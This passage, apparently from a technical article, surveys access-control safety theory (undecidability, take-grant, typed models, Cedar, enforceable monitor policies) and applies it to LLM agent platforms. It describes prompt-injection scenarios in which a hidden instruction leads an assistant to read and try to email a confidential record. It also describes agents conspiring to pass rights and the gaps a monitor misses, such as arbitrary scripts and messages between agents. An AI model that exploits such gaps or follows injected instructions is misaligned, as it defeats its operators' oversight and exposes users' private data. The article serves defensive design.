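The problem becomes harder, and is *NP-complete*, if the commands are part of the input, as they would be for a tool that has to check any mono-operational system. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would provide one for every problem in the class. The proof uses the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains *k* points that are all linked to each other. Harrison and colleagues represent the network in the matrix by entering a right in a cell for each link. They then add one command with *k* parameters, which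 enters a right *r* in a cell if every pair of parameters is linked. The right can leak exactly when the network contains *k* such points, so the difficulty comes from the command's long condition.

In 1976 Harrison and colleagues added that the problem "almost certainly" takes exponential time. This view was reasonable but has since lost some of its support. Theorists later based many such statements on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for *n* true-or-false variables that satisfy a formula made of three-part clauses. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some constant *c* > 0. It would also have implied an exponential lower bound for the clique problem. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. The complexity theorist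 Lance Fortnow explains in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the bounds derived from the hypothesis may still be true, and that the new algorithm does not extend to all problems in NP. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms (the P versus NP question).

The refutation makes no practical difference to anyone checking a policy. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will beat the method that ordinary SAT solvers use. Those solvers handle many large practical problems well, and a mono-operational safety check could be translated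 into a form they accept.

### Two errors and another definition

Decades after the 1976 paper, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in it. The first, which several popular textbooks had repeated, is in the argument for mono-operational systems. For example, a system may have one subject, which holds the right *r* over itself, and two commands, one that deletes *r* from that cell and one that enters it. Running them in that order leaks *r* by the 1976 definition, because the cell did not contain *r* immediately before the second command. The proof leaves out deletions, but without this one there is no leak.

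The corrected proof distinguishes five cases, according to what the shortest route to a leak creates first, and limits the length of that route in each case. For Dana's matrix, the limits range from 113 commands, if the route creates nothing, to 188, if it destroys an existing object and creates it again. All five limits are polynomial, so the problem is still NP-complete.

The second error concerns the narrower question of whether a right can leak to one particular object, such as Dana's records. Harrison and colleagues claimed that this question reduces to the general one. Their method puts a marker right in the object's diagonal cell and adds a command that enters a second new right if somebody holds the right in question over the marked object. Tripunitara and Li list five ways this fails. For example, an object that is not a subject has no row and therefore no diagonal cell, and destroying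 and recreating the object removes the marker. Some subject may also hold the right over the object from the start, in which case the command can enter the second new right without any leak.

Even a correct version would have gone in the wrong direction. Translating a question into an undecidable one does not show that the original is undecidable, since an easy question can be translated into a hard one. Tripunitara and Li instead translated the general question into the narrower one. They ask the narrower question about each existing object and about one subject that does not exist yet, which makes seven questions for Dana's matrix. An algorithm that could answer these questions for every system would also answer the general question. Since the general question is undecidable, the narrower one is too.

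These errors led Tripunitara and Li to doubt the definition itself. They propose *simple-safety*, under which a system is unsafe if, after some command finishes, a cell can contain a right that it did not contain at the start. Suppose a platform suspends the assistant's right to send mail every night and restores it every morning. Each restoration is a leak under the 1976 definition but, correctly, not under simple-safety, because the assistant had the right at the start. Tripunitara and Li also observe that the original proof for mono-operational systems is correct if one reads "safe" this way, and they think Harrison and colleagues probably meant it this way.

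Each definition has three versions, which apply to any cell, the cells for one object, or the cell for one subject and one object. Dana is usually concerned with the last, for instance whether the helper can ever read the records. Tripunitara and Li prove that all three versions of simple-safety are undecidable, so choosing a more sensible definition does not make safety decidable.

Simple-safety can miss a right that an agent holds only briefly. A platform may lend an agent a credential for a single call, which is long enough to copy the records. If the designers model the loan as one command that enters a right and then deletes it, the loan counts as a leak under the 1976 definition but not under simple-safety. They can avoid the problem by modelling the grant and its withdrawal as two commands, so that the right is present in a configuration between them.

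### Real systems are finite

No real computer has an endless tape. If a platform limits the number of agents and files, the matrix has only finitely many possible contents. An algorithm can then examine every configuration that the commands can reach, so the safety question becomes decidable.

Harrison and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their third theorem covers systems without create commands, where no new subjects or objects can be added to those present at the start. Safety in these systems is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. The proof, which the paper only sketches, uses the same construction as before. If a Turing machine needs only a polynomial amount of tape, the initial matrix can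 include a subject for every cell, so the commands never have to create one.

A limit on size is not enough by itself, because the number of possible matrices can still be enormous. Dana's matrix has 18 cells, and each can hold any combination of four rights, so there are 2<sup>72</sup> possible matrices, or about 4.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>. With ten agents and 40 other objects, the number is 2<sup>2000</sup>, which has more than 600 digits.

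These are worst cases, and the commands may reach only a tiny part of the total. If Dana's system has only the three delegation commands, they can add just three rights to the matrix, so a person could check the eight reachable configurations by hand. An algorithm always exists because real systems are finite, but whether it finishes in a reasonable time depends on the commands. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a parallel result about the behaviour of agents, which is undecidable in general and PSPACE-complete once context, stored values and running time are limited.

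### Which features matter on an agent platform

The 1976 proof that the safety question is undecidable needs no assumption about how subjects choose what to do. At each step of the construction only one command can run, and the computation takes place in the matrix. A platform whose agents were simple scripts could therefore have the same difficulty. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the mismatch between trust and authorisation in LLM agents, equates predicting an agent's actions with the halting problem, but the undecidability of the safety question does not depend on language models being unpredictable.

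What matters is which commands the platform offers, and two features deserve particular attention. One is the creation of sub-agents. Suppose an agent can start another and receives the right to delegate to it:

```
command SPAWN(parent, child)
    create subject child
    enter delegate into (parent, child)
end
```

This takes two operations, so the system is no longer mono-operational. The second operation also links each child to its parent. If children can start their own children, the chain can grow without limit, much as the *own* links extend the tape.

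The other feature is conditional re-granting, in which the platform grants some rights when others are present. For example, a platform might let the assistant send a draft once a reviewer has marked it "approved", then remove the mark so that the approval works only once. If the mark is a right in the matrix, this rule tests one cell and changes others, as the Turing machine's commands do. With enough such rules, the matrix can store intermediate results and the rules can act on them. Without any conditions, every command could run at any time, and it would be fairly obvious from the list of commands which rights could leak. The question remains undecidable even for systems that have no delete or destroy operations.

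The safety question can still be decidable on a platform with both features. For example, SPAWN and the three delegation commands are easy to analyse together, because a new agent can obtain only rights that its parent has or later receives. The danger is that approvals, escalations and temporary grants accumulate one by one, each for a good reason, until nobody can tell what they allow in combination.

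An operator can prevent leaks without being able to predict them. Rothstein suggests checking a policy before every *enter* operation. The policy is an algorithm that returns yes or no for each combination of subject, object and right, and the system enters the right only if the result is yes. If the initial matrix agrees with the policy, every later one will too, since no other operation adds a right. If Dana's policy allowed only Dana and the assistant to read the records, the system would not give *read* to the helper or to any sub-agent, however long the chain.

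The policy has to apply to agents that nobody has created yet. Refusing them all access is safe, but it blocks a sub-agent that needs the records for a legitimate part of the report. The check covers only permissions, not what the helper can learn from the assistant's messages.

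## Models in which the spread of rights can be decided

Checking every *enter* operation against a policy stops leaks as they happen, but it does not let Dana predict where rights could go. An operator can also restrict the commands enough that an algorithm can decide the safety question. Since 1976, researchers have found several sets of restrictions that make this possible and still allow useful systems.

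### Take and grant

The take-grant model replaces the open-ended list of commands with four fixed rules. In its graph of points and arrows, the label on an arrow from *x* to *y* lists the rights that *x* holds over *y*. Objects are passive, but they can hold rights, as a folder might hold credentials. Two rights, *take* and *grant*, control how the others move. In the version that Snyder (1980) uses in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, a subject *x* can apply these rules:

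- *Take*: if *x* holds *take* over *y*, and *y* holds a right over *z*, then *x* can acquire that right over *z*.
- *Grant*: if *x* holds *grant* over *y*, and *x* holds a right over *z*, then *x* can give *y* that right over *z*.
- *Create*: *x* can create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- *Remove*: *x* can give up rights that it holds over *y*.

The arrows seem to have a direction, since *take* pulls rights towards its holder and *grant* pushes them away. Suppose a platform gives the assistant *take* over the helper, so that the assistant can collect anything the helper obtains. The helper holds nothing over the assistant. The platform's designers might expect rights to move only upwards, from the helper to its supervisor. The assistant can also read the records, and the two agents do the following:

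1. The helper creates a buffer and holds *take* and *grant* over it.
2. The assistant takes the *grant* right over the buffer from the helper.
3. The assistant grants the buffer the right to read the records.
4. The helper takes that right from the buffer.

The helper can now read the records, so a right has moved against the direction of supervision. Snyder gives a similar sequence for an arrow labelled *grant*. Bishop observes that neither the direction nor the label of the arrow matters when the two subjects cooperate.

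This symmetry makes the safety question easy to answer. An *island* is a group of subjects connected by *take* or *grant* arrows with no objects in between, and it includes every subject that can be reached this way. Any right that one member holds can spread to all the others.

Rights can also pass between islands through objects, but only along certain paths. A shared folder connects two agents when one can grant to it and the other can take from it. If both can only take, neither can put a right into the folder, and if both can only grant, neither can get a right out. A *bridge* is a path between two subjects, with only objects in between, that has one of two forms. Either it consists of *take* arrows that all point the same way, or it has a single *grant* arrow, pointing either way, and any *take* arrows on either side point towards it.

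The *can-share* theorem uses these terms to state exactly when *x* can acquire a right over *y* that it does not already hold. All four of these conditions must be true of the initial graph:

1. Some point *s* holds the right over *y*.
2. Some subject *s*′ can collect the right, because it is *s* itself or a path of *take* arrows leads from it to *s*.
3. Some subject *x*′ can deliver the right, because it is *x* itself or a path of *take* arrows followed by one *grant* arrow leads from it to *x*.
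4. A chain of islands, each joined to the next by a bridge, connects *s*′ to *x*′.

In the example, the assistant is both *s* and *s*′, the helper is both *x* and *x*′, and they belong to one island, so the theorem predicts the leak without anyone having to think of the buffer. An algorithm can check the conditions by searching the graph, in time proportional to the number of points and arrows. Subjects can create any number of new points, but the algorithm can ignore them because the definitions of islands and bridges already account for everything new points could contribute.

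The take-grant rules are not mono-operational, as Bishop (1990) states in *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*. The *create* rule adds a point and an arrow together. Bishop's 1988 report was therefore wrong to attribute this result to the rules being mono-operational. Take-grant is outside the class that Harrison and colleagues proved decidable, but it is much easier to analyse than most systems in that class.

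### Theft and conspiracy

The can-share theorem assumes that every subject cooperates. Snyder also defined *can-steal*, which is true if a subject can obtain a right it lacks without any original holder of the right granting it to anyone. A subject can do this exactly when it can acquire *take* over something that holds the right.

In the buffer example, nobody holds *take* over the assistant, so the helper cannot steal the right to read the records. It can get the right only if the assistant grants it. The helper can steal the right if Dana, as the assistant's supervisor, holds *take* over the assistant. Dana, the assistant and the helper then form one island, so Dana's *take* right can reach the helper if Dana passes it on, and the helper can use it to take the read right from the assistant. Snyder's definition allows for Dana's help, on the grounds that someone could dupe an owner into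 helping.

Can-steal is the wrong test for the assistant, because an injected instruction could make the assistant grant the right. Dana should rely on can-share instead, unless something outside the formal model prevents the assistant from granting the right.

Snyder also worked out the minimum number of subjects that must act before a right can spread, called the *conspiracy*. A subject's *access set* contains the subject itself and every point from which it can collect rights or to which it can deliver them. The algorithm draws a graph with a point for each subject and links two subjects if a right can pass between them through something in both their access sets. A folder from which both can only take does not count. The minimum number of conspirators is the number of subjects on the shortest path from one that can collect the right from its source to one that can deliver it to the recipient.

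The buffer example needs two conspirators, so either agent could prevent the leak by refusing. Requiring more conspirators offers some protection, but less than it would among people with separate interests. Two agents may run on the same model and read the same record, so one injected instruction could lead both to take part. Snyder left open how to identify the conspirators afterwards, since they can remove rights to hide what they did. An operator can avoid that problem by logging every change to the graph.

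Take-grant's main weakness is that it cannot distinguish between rights. Members of an island can share everything, so a platform cannot let the assistant pass on access to the draft without also letting it pass on access to the records. Bishop's 1990 paper shows that complete isolation requires removing every bridge, and every similar path for information, between any two subjects. If the platform did this, the assistant and the helper could not work together at all.

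### One condition or two

In 1978, Harrison and Ruzzo tried to find a more general dividing line between decidable and undecidable cases by studying *monotonic* systems, whose commands can add rights, subjects and objects but not remove them. According to the summary in Sandhu's *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (1992), safety in these systems is decidable if every command has only one condition, and undecidable in general if commands can have two.

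A command with one condition can test only one cell of the matrix. DELEGATE_read tests two, because it has to check that the giver holds the right and may pass rights to the receiver. Almost any sensible rule for delegation needs both tests, so a platform cannot realistically keep to one condition per command. But exceeding that limit does not necessarily make safety undecidable for a particular system. The take and grant rules have two conditions each, and safety under them can be decided in linear time.

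### Fixed types

Sandhu found a more useful restriction, which is to give every subject and object a permanent type. In *The Schematic Protection Model* (1988), an administrator writes the main policy once, in terms of types, before anyone uses the system. A subject can copy a right to another subject only if it holds the right in a copyable form, a link exists between the two subjects, and a *filter* allows rights of that kind to pass between subjects of those types. On Dana's platform, for example, the filter from assistants to helpers could allow the right to read a draft but block the right to read a record.

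The administrator also lists which types can create which. If assistants can create helpers and helpers can create assistants, the list contains a cycle, and safety is undecidable in general. Safety is decidable if the list has no cycles, and remains so if a type can create more of its own type, provided that the creation is *attenuating*, meaning that the child is no more powerful than its parent. In Sandhu's definition, any right that the child receives at creation must also go to the parent, and if the parent receives a right over the child, it must receive the same right over itself. Without the second condition, the parent might be able to give others a link to the child but not to itself, and the child could then receive rights that the parent never could.

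These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. According to course slides from UC Davis (2026), take-grant is not attenuating when written in Sandhu's notation, because subjects create subjects and get no rights over themselves.

The 1992 model adds types to the access matrix of Harrison and colleagues. Its commands have the same form, except that each parameter has a type. If commands only add to the matrix and the creation list has no cycles, an algorithm can decide safety in two stages. It first runs each creation command once for every possible combination of parents, beginning with the types that nothing else creates. It then runs all the other commands until the matrix stops changing. The final matrix contains every right that the original subjects could obtain over the original objects, and also shows the most rights that any later subject of a given origin could obtain.

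Suppose Dana's platform starts without a helper. An assistant can create helpers and receives *delegate* over each one, and the only other command is DELEGATE_read. The algorithm creates one helper, since there is one assistant. When it runs DELEGATE_read, the helper gains access to the records, so the platform is unsafe. The designers then give records and drafts different types and restrict DELEGATE_read to drafts. Now the helper gains access only to the draft. The same is true of every other helper the assistant might create, because one helper can represent all of them.

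The general problem is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, even if no command creates anything. As with mono-operational systems, the difficulty comes from long conditions. Sandhu showed that the problem can be decided in time polynomial in the size of the initial matrix if each command has at most three parameters. DELEGATE_read has three: the giver, the receiver and the object.

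Types can also limit what a reader does with a document. In one of Sandhu's examples, Tom allows Dick to read a document but does not want Dick's programs to copy it for Harry. Dick receives a right that he can use only to create a *confined* subject, which can read the document. The commands never let any subject of this type write to an object or create one. The method works against malicious programs but cannot stop Dick from telling Harry what the document says. An assistant confined this way could not write Dana's report either. Sandhu mentions an extension in which programs may make copies, as long as Tom also controls the copies.

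Real platforms remove rights as well as add them. Sandhu argues that an analysis can ignore a removal if someone can later restore the right, since the worst case is that they do. This applies when an administrator suspends the assistant's access and can switch it back on. It does not apply to a right that expires after a fixed number of uses, such as an approval to send one email. Designers can still treat that approval as permanent in the analysis. They may get false alarms, but they will not miss a new right that the assistant could obtain, because these commands never test whether a right is absent.

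### Systems controlled by owners

In *discretionary access control*, which most everyday systems use, the owner of a file decides who else can use it. Some security researchers had concluded from the 1976 theorem that safety is undecidable in these systems. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call this conclusion a myth. The general access matrix can represent many systems in which owners control nothing, so undecidability in the general model does not imply undecidability in systems with a specific set of owner commands.

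They showed this for a scheme by Graham and Denning, which was the earliest of its kind as far as they knew. Every object has an owner, and every subject except the root subject has exactly one owner. Owners can grant rights over what they own. Other subjects can pass on a right only if they hold it with a *copy flag*. An owner can also destroy a subject it owns and become the owner of everything that subject owned.

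The analyst lists the subjects that Dana trusts not to change any rights. A right that a subject lacks over an existing object can then leak only if an untrusted subject holds that right with a copy flag, or owns the object, its owner, or anyone further up the chain of ownership. Checking for both conditions takes time that grows at most with the cube of the input size. Li and Tripunitara also report an algorithm that takes time proportional to the fourth power of the input size for the scheme by Griffiths and Wade, on which most relational databases base their access control.

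If Dana owns the records and the assistant has a read right without a copy flag, the helper cannot gain access unless Dana grants it. This holds only if the assistant has its own identity. If it runs under Dana's account, the system cannot distinguish its commands from Dana's, and Dana no longer counts as trusted.

Harrison and colleagues deleted trusted people from the matrix. Li and Tripunitara also correct this, because rights can still pass through a trusted person who runs no commands. For example, if the assistant held *take* over Dana, it could acquire Dana's rights without Dana doing anything, and deleting Dana's row would hide this. The analyst should instead keep Dana's row and column and assume only that Dana runs no commands.

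| Model | Restriction | Time to decide safety | What the restriction rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic, one condition | Commands only add, and each tests one cell | Decidable | Delegation rules that check both the right and the receiver |
| Take-grant | Four fixed rules | Linear in the size of the graph | Limits on which rights connected subjects can share |
| Schematic protection | Fixed types, with no creation cycles except attenuating loops | Polynomial in the initial number of subjects, but possibly exponential in the number of types | Types that create each other, and removals that nobody can undo |
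| Typed access matrix | Fixed types, no creation cycles, and commands that only add | NP-hard | The same, apart from some loops |
| Typed access matrix, three parameters | The same, with at most three parameters per command | Polynomial in the size of the initial matrix | Single rules that involve four or more parties |
| Graham and Denning | Fixed commands for owners and copy flags | At most cubic | Custom rules that grant one right when others are present |

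### Roles and trust between organisations

Large organisations usually attach rights to *roles*, such as accountant or reviewer, and assign people to those roles. The safety question then concerns the administrators who make the assignments. For example, a junior administrator may be allowed to make someone a reviewer only if that person is already an employee, and several such steps could give the person a role that nobody intended them to have. Jha, Li and colleagues showed that analysing these policies is PSPACE-complete in general. Some restricted versions are NP-complete, and the same researchers identified two that can be solved in polynomial time.

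Despite these results, people have built tools, including one that Shahen, Niu and Tripunitara present in *Cree* for role policies that also depend on time. They note that partly trusted administrators may collude to reach a state that violates the organisation's policy. An agent that manages staff accounts would be one of those administrators, so the analyst should include it among the possible colluders.

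*Trust management* covers cases where no single administrator is in charge. Dana's company might let anyone the partner firm certifies act as a reviewer, and the firm might in turn rely on a professional body. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough studied languages for such statements and found that most of their safety questions can be answered in polynomial time, even though delegation makes these languages more flexible than the access matrix. The hardest questions concern *containment*, such as whether everyone who can read the records will always be an employee of one of the two firms. How hard these are depends on how expressive the language is.

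### Checking a fixed policy with a solver

Many companies now write their access rules in a policy language and use a solver to check them. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, is a good example. A Cedar policy permits or forbids requests, each of which has a principal, an action, a resource and a context with further details. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permits it. Dana's company could write this rule for the assistant:

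```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"send",
  resource == Service::"mail"
) when {
  context.recipient == Contact::"partner"
};
```

Even if the rule looks safe by itself, another policy might permit all company software to send mail to anyone. An analyst can use a solver to search for a permitted request in which the assistant sends mail to someone other than the partner. Cedar's designers left out loops and other features that would make this search undecidable. The analysis tool translates the policies into logical formulas, and the solver either finds such a request or proves that none exists, without having to try recipients one at a time. Analysts can check in the same way whether an edit to a policy permits anything new.

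The result describes what a given set of policies permits, but the safety question is about what can happen after people and agents change those policies or the data they use. Suppose that only members of a group called "reviewers" can read the records. The solver can confirm that no one outside the group has access. But if the assistant can add members to the group, it can add the helper, which can then read the records even though the solver's answer was correct.

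To answer the safety question, the analyst also has to model the operations that change groups and policies. One method is to prove that no permitted change can take the system from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. If the system starts in an acceptable state, then no sequence of changes, however long, can lead to a leak. The proof may require a stricter definition of "acceptable" than the one Dana cares about. For example, the definition might also have to require that no agent can edit the group of reviewers.

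### A bounded search of tool calls

Researchers have begun to apply automated analysis to agents' tool calls. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Under the current protocol, descriptions of what a tool does are minimal and optional. The extension would require each tool's provider to label what the tool can do, how confidential its data are and how trustworthy its output is.

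One example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to a colleague explaining the change. No attacker is involved, and the agent needs all three tools for its job.

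Doshi and colleagues described this setting in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Their model contains the steps of a run, the tools, and the messages between them, labelled for confidentiality and integrity. It defines a leak as private data reaching a tool that should not receive them. It also includes safeguards, such as asking the user to confirm that the agent may disclose something. Alloy's analyser examines every possible run up to a chosen size.

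Without the safeguards, the analyser quickly found runs in which private data ended up in an external email. With them, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants. This is good evidence that the rules work together without making the agent useless, but it applies only to the design. The model assumes that the labels are correct, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the component that would intercept real tool calls.

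The search also does not prove that longer runs are safe. If the shortest route to a leak takes twelve steps, a search of all runs of up to ten steps will miss it. For mono-operational systems, there is a proof that if any leak is possible, one will occur within the limits. An Alloy user instead picks the limit, usually based on how long the search takes. The search is still worth running because many design errors show up in small examples, but covering runs of every length requires either a similar theorem or a proof that every step preserves safety.

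### Restrictions an agent platform could accept

Fixed agent types are probably the easiest restriction to accept, because developers already tend to build agents for particular jobs, such as research or review. The platform would have to prevent changes to an agent's type during a task. An agent that turned out to need more access would have to hand the work to an agent of another type, which the platform or the user would create.

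Ruling out creation cycles is also less restrictive than it sounds, because it limits the depth of a chain of agents but not the number of agents. An assistant can create a thousand helpers, provided that helpers cannot create assistants. A platform might use three types, where coordinators can create only workers, workers can create only checkers, and checkers can create nothing. The restriction is a problem for agents that repeatedly split a task into smaller parts, to a depth that nobody fixed beforehand. These agents can use Sandhu's exception, which allows a type to create more of itself as long as each child starts with no more rights than its parent has.

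A ban on re-granting is stricter. If none of the rights Dana gives the assistant has a copy flag, the assistant cannot pass any of them on, and the analysis becomes very short. But Dana would have to approve every helper's access to the draft personally. A filter by type is a better compromise for most tasks. It could let assistants pass on access to drafts but never to records or the mail service.

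The platform should also keep its rules for granting rights small and few. Three parameters per rule are enough to identify a giver, a receiver and an object. Customers will ask for more elaborate rules, such as one that grants access when two managers and a security officer have all approved. The platform can often split such a rule into smaller ones that record each approval separately. It should then run the analysis again on the whole set.

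## Predicting an agent and bounding it

Suppose the type restrictions work, and an analysis shows that Dana's assistant will never hold any right beyond those in its row. The analysis still doesn't show whether the assistant will use its *send* right to mail a record to a stranger, because that depends on how the assistant behaves, not on the commands that change the matrix. It also doesn't show whether a particular email is the one Dana had in mind, because that depends on Dana.

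A recent argument that access control cannot work for agents conflates three separate problems: whether a right can leak, whether an agent will take a given action, and whether that action fits what the user wanted.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

*SoK* sets the argument out in full. Its steps are:

1. An agent with external memory that can call tools repeatedly is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.
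2. "This agent never generates actions that violate its permissions, whatever the input" is a statement about the agent's behaviour, not about the wording of its prompt.
3. Some agents have this property, such as one that does nothing. Others lack it, such as one that runs any code it receives.
4. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, one that concerns behaviour and that some programs have and others lack.
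5. No general method can therefore verify, before an agent runs, that it will stay within its permissions.
6. Static access control, which fixes permissions in advance, is therefore "structurally incapable" of governing agents.

*SoK* also proves the fifth step directly. For any Turing machine *M* and input *w*, one can write an agent whose prompt tells it to ignore outside instructions, simulate *M* on *w*, and carry out a forbidden action called DELETE_ROOT if and only if *M* halts. A perfect verifier would classify this agent as unsafe exactly when *M* halts, so it would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

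The first five steps hold for idealised agents, but it is reasonable to accept the fifth as a description of real agents too, because nobody can work out what a large language model will do on every possible input. In principle, Franco and Gershenson's result shows that a real agent's limited memory makes the problem decidable, though PSPACE-complete. The theorem also rules out only a verifier that works for *every* agent, and an agent that has no tool for deleting files is easy to verify.

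The sixth step doesn't follow, because access control does not depend on prediction. Suppose the agent that simulates *M* runs behind a monitor whose list of permitted calls leaves out DELETE_ROOT. If *M* runs forever, the agent never makes the call. If *M* halts, the agent makes the call and the monitor refuses it. The monitor needs no information about *M*. The property in *SoK* concerns the actions an agent *generates*, but the owner of the files cares about the actions the system *executes*. The system executes only permitted calls from any agent behind this monitor, so the property, when defined on executed actions, holds for every such agent and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

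*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) makes the same point about ordinary programs. One of its examples is a rule that a program must never write to the part of a disk from which the computer starts. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program obeys this rule is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program when it is about to write there.

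Bhattarai and Vu (2026) state a version for agents in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. The model proposes an action from a finite list, with parameters of fixed types. A function σ then returns "allow" or "deny" based on the action, its parameters and a context that includes the user's identity. If σ returns "allow", a trusted adapter makes the actual call. Their theorem assumes that σ is deterministic and correctly implemented, that every call passes through it, and that no language model takes part in the decision. Under these conditions, no sequence of model outputs can make the system execute an action that is off the list or that σ denies.

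The proof is almost immediate, but the result holds for any model and any injected text, with or without a limit on memory. It does not cover harm done through allowed actions. As Bhattarai and Vu point out, a user with the right to send email can send a harmful message.

*SoK* argues that even a monitor that considers the context of a call can miss an agent's plan. An agent may run `ls -la`, which only lists files, as preparation for `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything. A monitor checking the first command could foresee the deletion only by predicting the agent. But the monitor can allow the listing and refuse the deletion when the agent attempts it. The objection matters only if every step is permitted and the harm comes from the combination. Even then, a monitor that remembers earlier steps can often do without prediction.

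Another example in *SoK* is more troublesome. An agent with the right to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. The monitor allows both because one right covers both, which is a fault of coarse permissions and has nothing to do with Rice's theorem. *SoK* proposes to decide such cases with a ratio,

(*T*<sub>B</sub> × *T*<sub>I</sub>) / *R*<sub>P</sub>,

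where *T*<sub>B</sub> is the trust in the agent's information, *T*<sub>I</sub> the trust in its plan and *R*<sub>P</sub> the risk of the action. The system allows the action if the ratio is high, asks the user if it is middling and refuses if it is low. This could distinguish the meeting notes from the password links. It also gives attackers a new target, since anyone who can inflate the trust estimates can get an action through. The ratio is therefore more useful inside a fixed limit than as a replacement for one.

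### Where undecidability does matter

A monitor can detect that a call is not on the list of permitted calls, but not whether the task needed it. Finding the smallest set of permissions that an agent will use requires predicting its actions, and no method can do that for every agent. Designers have to approximate, and a safe approximation refuses some actions that it should allow. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, a checker that must accept only programs that eventually stop could accept those that stop within 100 steps. It would never accept a program that runs forever, but it would reject one that stops at step 101.

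A correct refusal can still harm the user. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a user whose assistant is trying to rent an apartment. The assistant may pay a holding deposit and send only the documents that the application requires. After it pays the deposit, the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID. A monitor stops the exchange, as its rules require, and the user loses the deposit and is left with an unfinished application. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy, but the user never got that choice.

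Undecidability also matters for tools that run arbitrary code. Suppose Dana's assistant may write and run scripts to add up figures. The tool-call monitor treats running a script as a single action. No algorithm can correctly predict for every script whether it will open a network connection. The monitor also cannot wait and block the connection when the script attempts it, because everything the script does happens inside one permitted call.

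The check therefore has to move to the operating system, which handles each attempt to open a file or a connection. The operating system can give the script's process read access to the approved records and no access to the network. The assistant is then free to write any script. A limit at this level that also covered address lookups would have stopped the ping attack on Claude Code.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

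In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch one run of a program and stop it before a violation. The sequence of actions in one run is a *trace*. The monitor sees the trace so far. It does not see future steps, or the other runs that the program might have had. An enforceable rule must therefore meet three conditions:

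- It judges each trace by itself. A program obeys the rule if every trace it can produce is acceptable.
- If it rejects a finite trace τ, it also rejects every continuation of τ. The program might stop right after τ, so the monitor cannot let τ pass in the hope that later steps will put things right.
- If it rejects a trace, it already rejects some finite beginning of that trace. Otherwise there would be no moment at which the monitor should step in.

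A rule that meets these conditions is a *trace-safety property*. (Schneider calls it a "safety property", but it is unrelated to the safety question about leaks.) Access control rules qualify because a violation is complete as soon as the program attempts a forbidden operation. "The report eventually goes out" does not qualify, because the assistant could still send the email after any finite trace without it. A monitor can therefore block emails the assistant shouldn't send, but it can't make the assistant send the report.

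Rules about information flow also fail. Whether an email reveals a secret depends partly on what the assistant would have written if the secret had been different, so checking the rule means comparing several runs. Such rules are called hyperproperties.

A monitor still cannot enforce some trace-safety properties, such as "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the mail service," because it cannot stop the clock. It could enforce a limit of ten execution steps by stopping the program before the eleventh. Hamlen and colleagues also require that the monitor be able to compute whether the rule rejects a given finite trace. They show that, for rules meeting all these conditions, a search through a program's possible runs may never end if there is no violation to find, as with the search for leaks in an access matrix. A monitor avoids the endless search because it follows only the run that actually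 happens.

Trace-safety properties can use the history of a run, which the access matrix does not record. Schneider describes them with *security automata*, which consist of states and the steps allowed in each state. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. For confidential files, it looks like this:

```
start --> [CLEAN] --- read a confidential file ---> [EXPOSED]
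           |   ^                                     |   ^
           +---+                                     +---+
      any other action                       any action except send
```

There is no arrow for *send* from the EXPOSED state, so the monitor refuses it there. Suppose that record 12 is approved for Dana's report, and that record 40, in the same store, is a confidential personnel file. An instruction hidden in record 12 tells the assistant to include the contents of record 40. The run then goes as follows:

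| Assistant's request | State before | Monitor | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read record 12 | CLEAN | allows | CLEAN |
| Write the draft | CLEAN | allows | CLEAN |
| Read record 40 | CLEAN | allows | EXPOSED |
| Add to the draft | EXPOSED | allows | EXPOSED |
| Send the draft to the partner firm | EXPOSED | refuses | EXPOSED |

The matrix allows all five requests. Without the hidden instruction, the assistant would not have read record 40, and the report would have gone out.

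Schneider's basic monitor ends the run at a violation. It could instead report the refusal and let the program try something else. This does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Continuing is usually better for an agent, which may be able to finish the task another way. But the agent may also look for another way to send, and Schneider warns that the definition of *send* must cover every route, including those deep in the system.

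In Dana's case, one such route is a message to the helper. If each agent has its own automaton, the helper is still in the CLEAN state after it receives a passage from record 40, so it could mail the passage if it had the *send* right. The monitor has to treat messages between agents as sends or move the helper to EXPOSED too. The state must also last as long as the data. If the assistant is back in CLEAN the next morning while the draft still contains record 40, it can send the draft.

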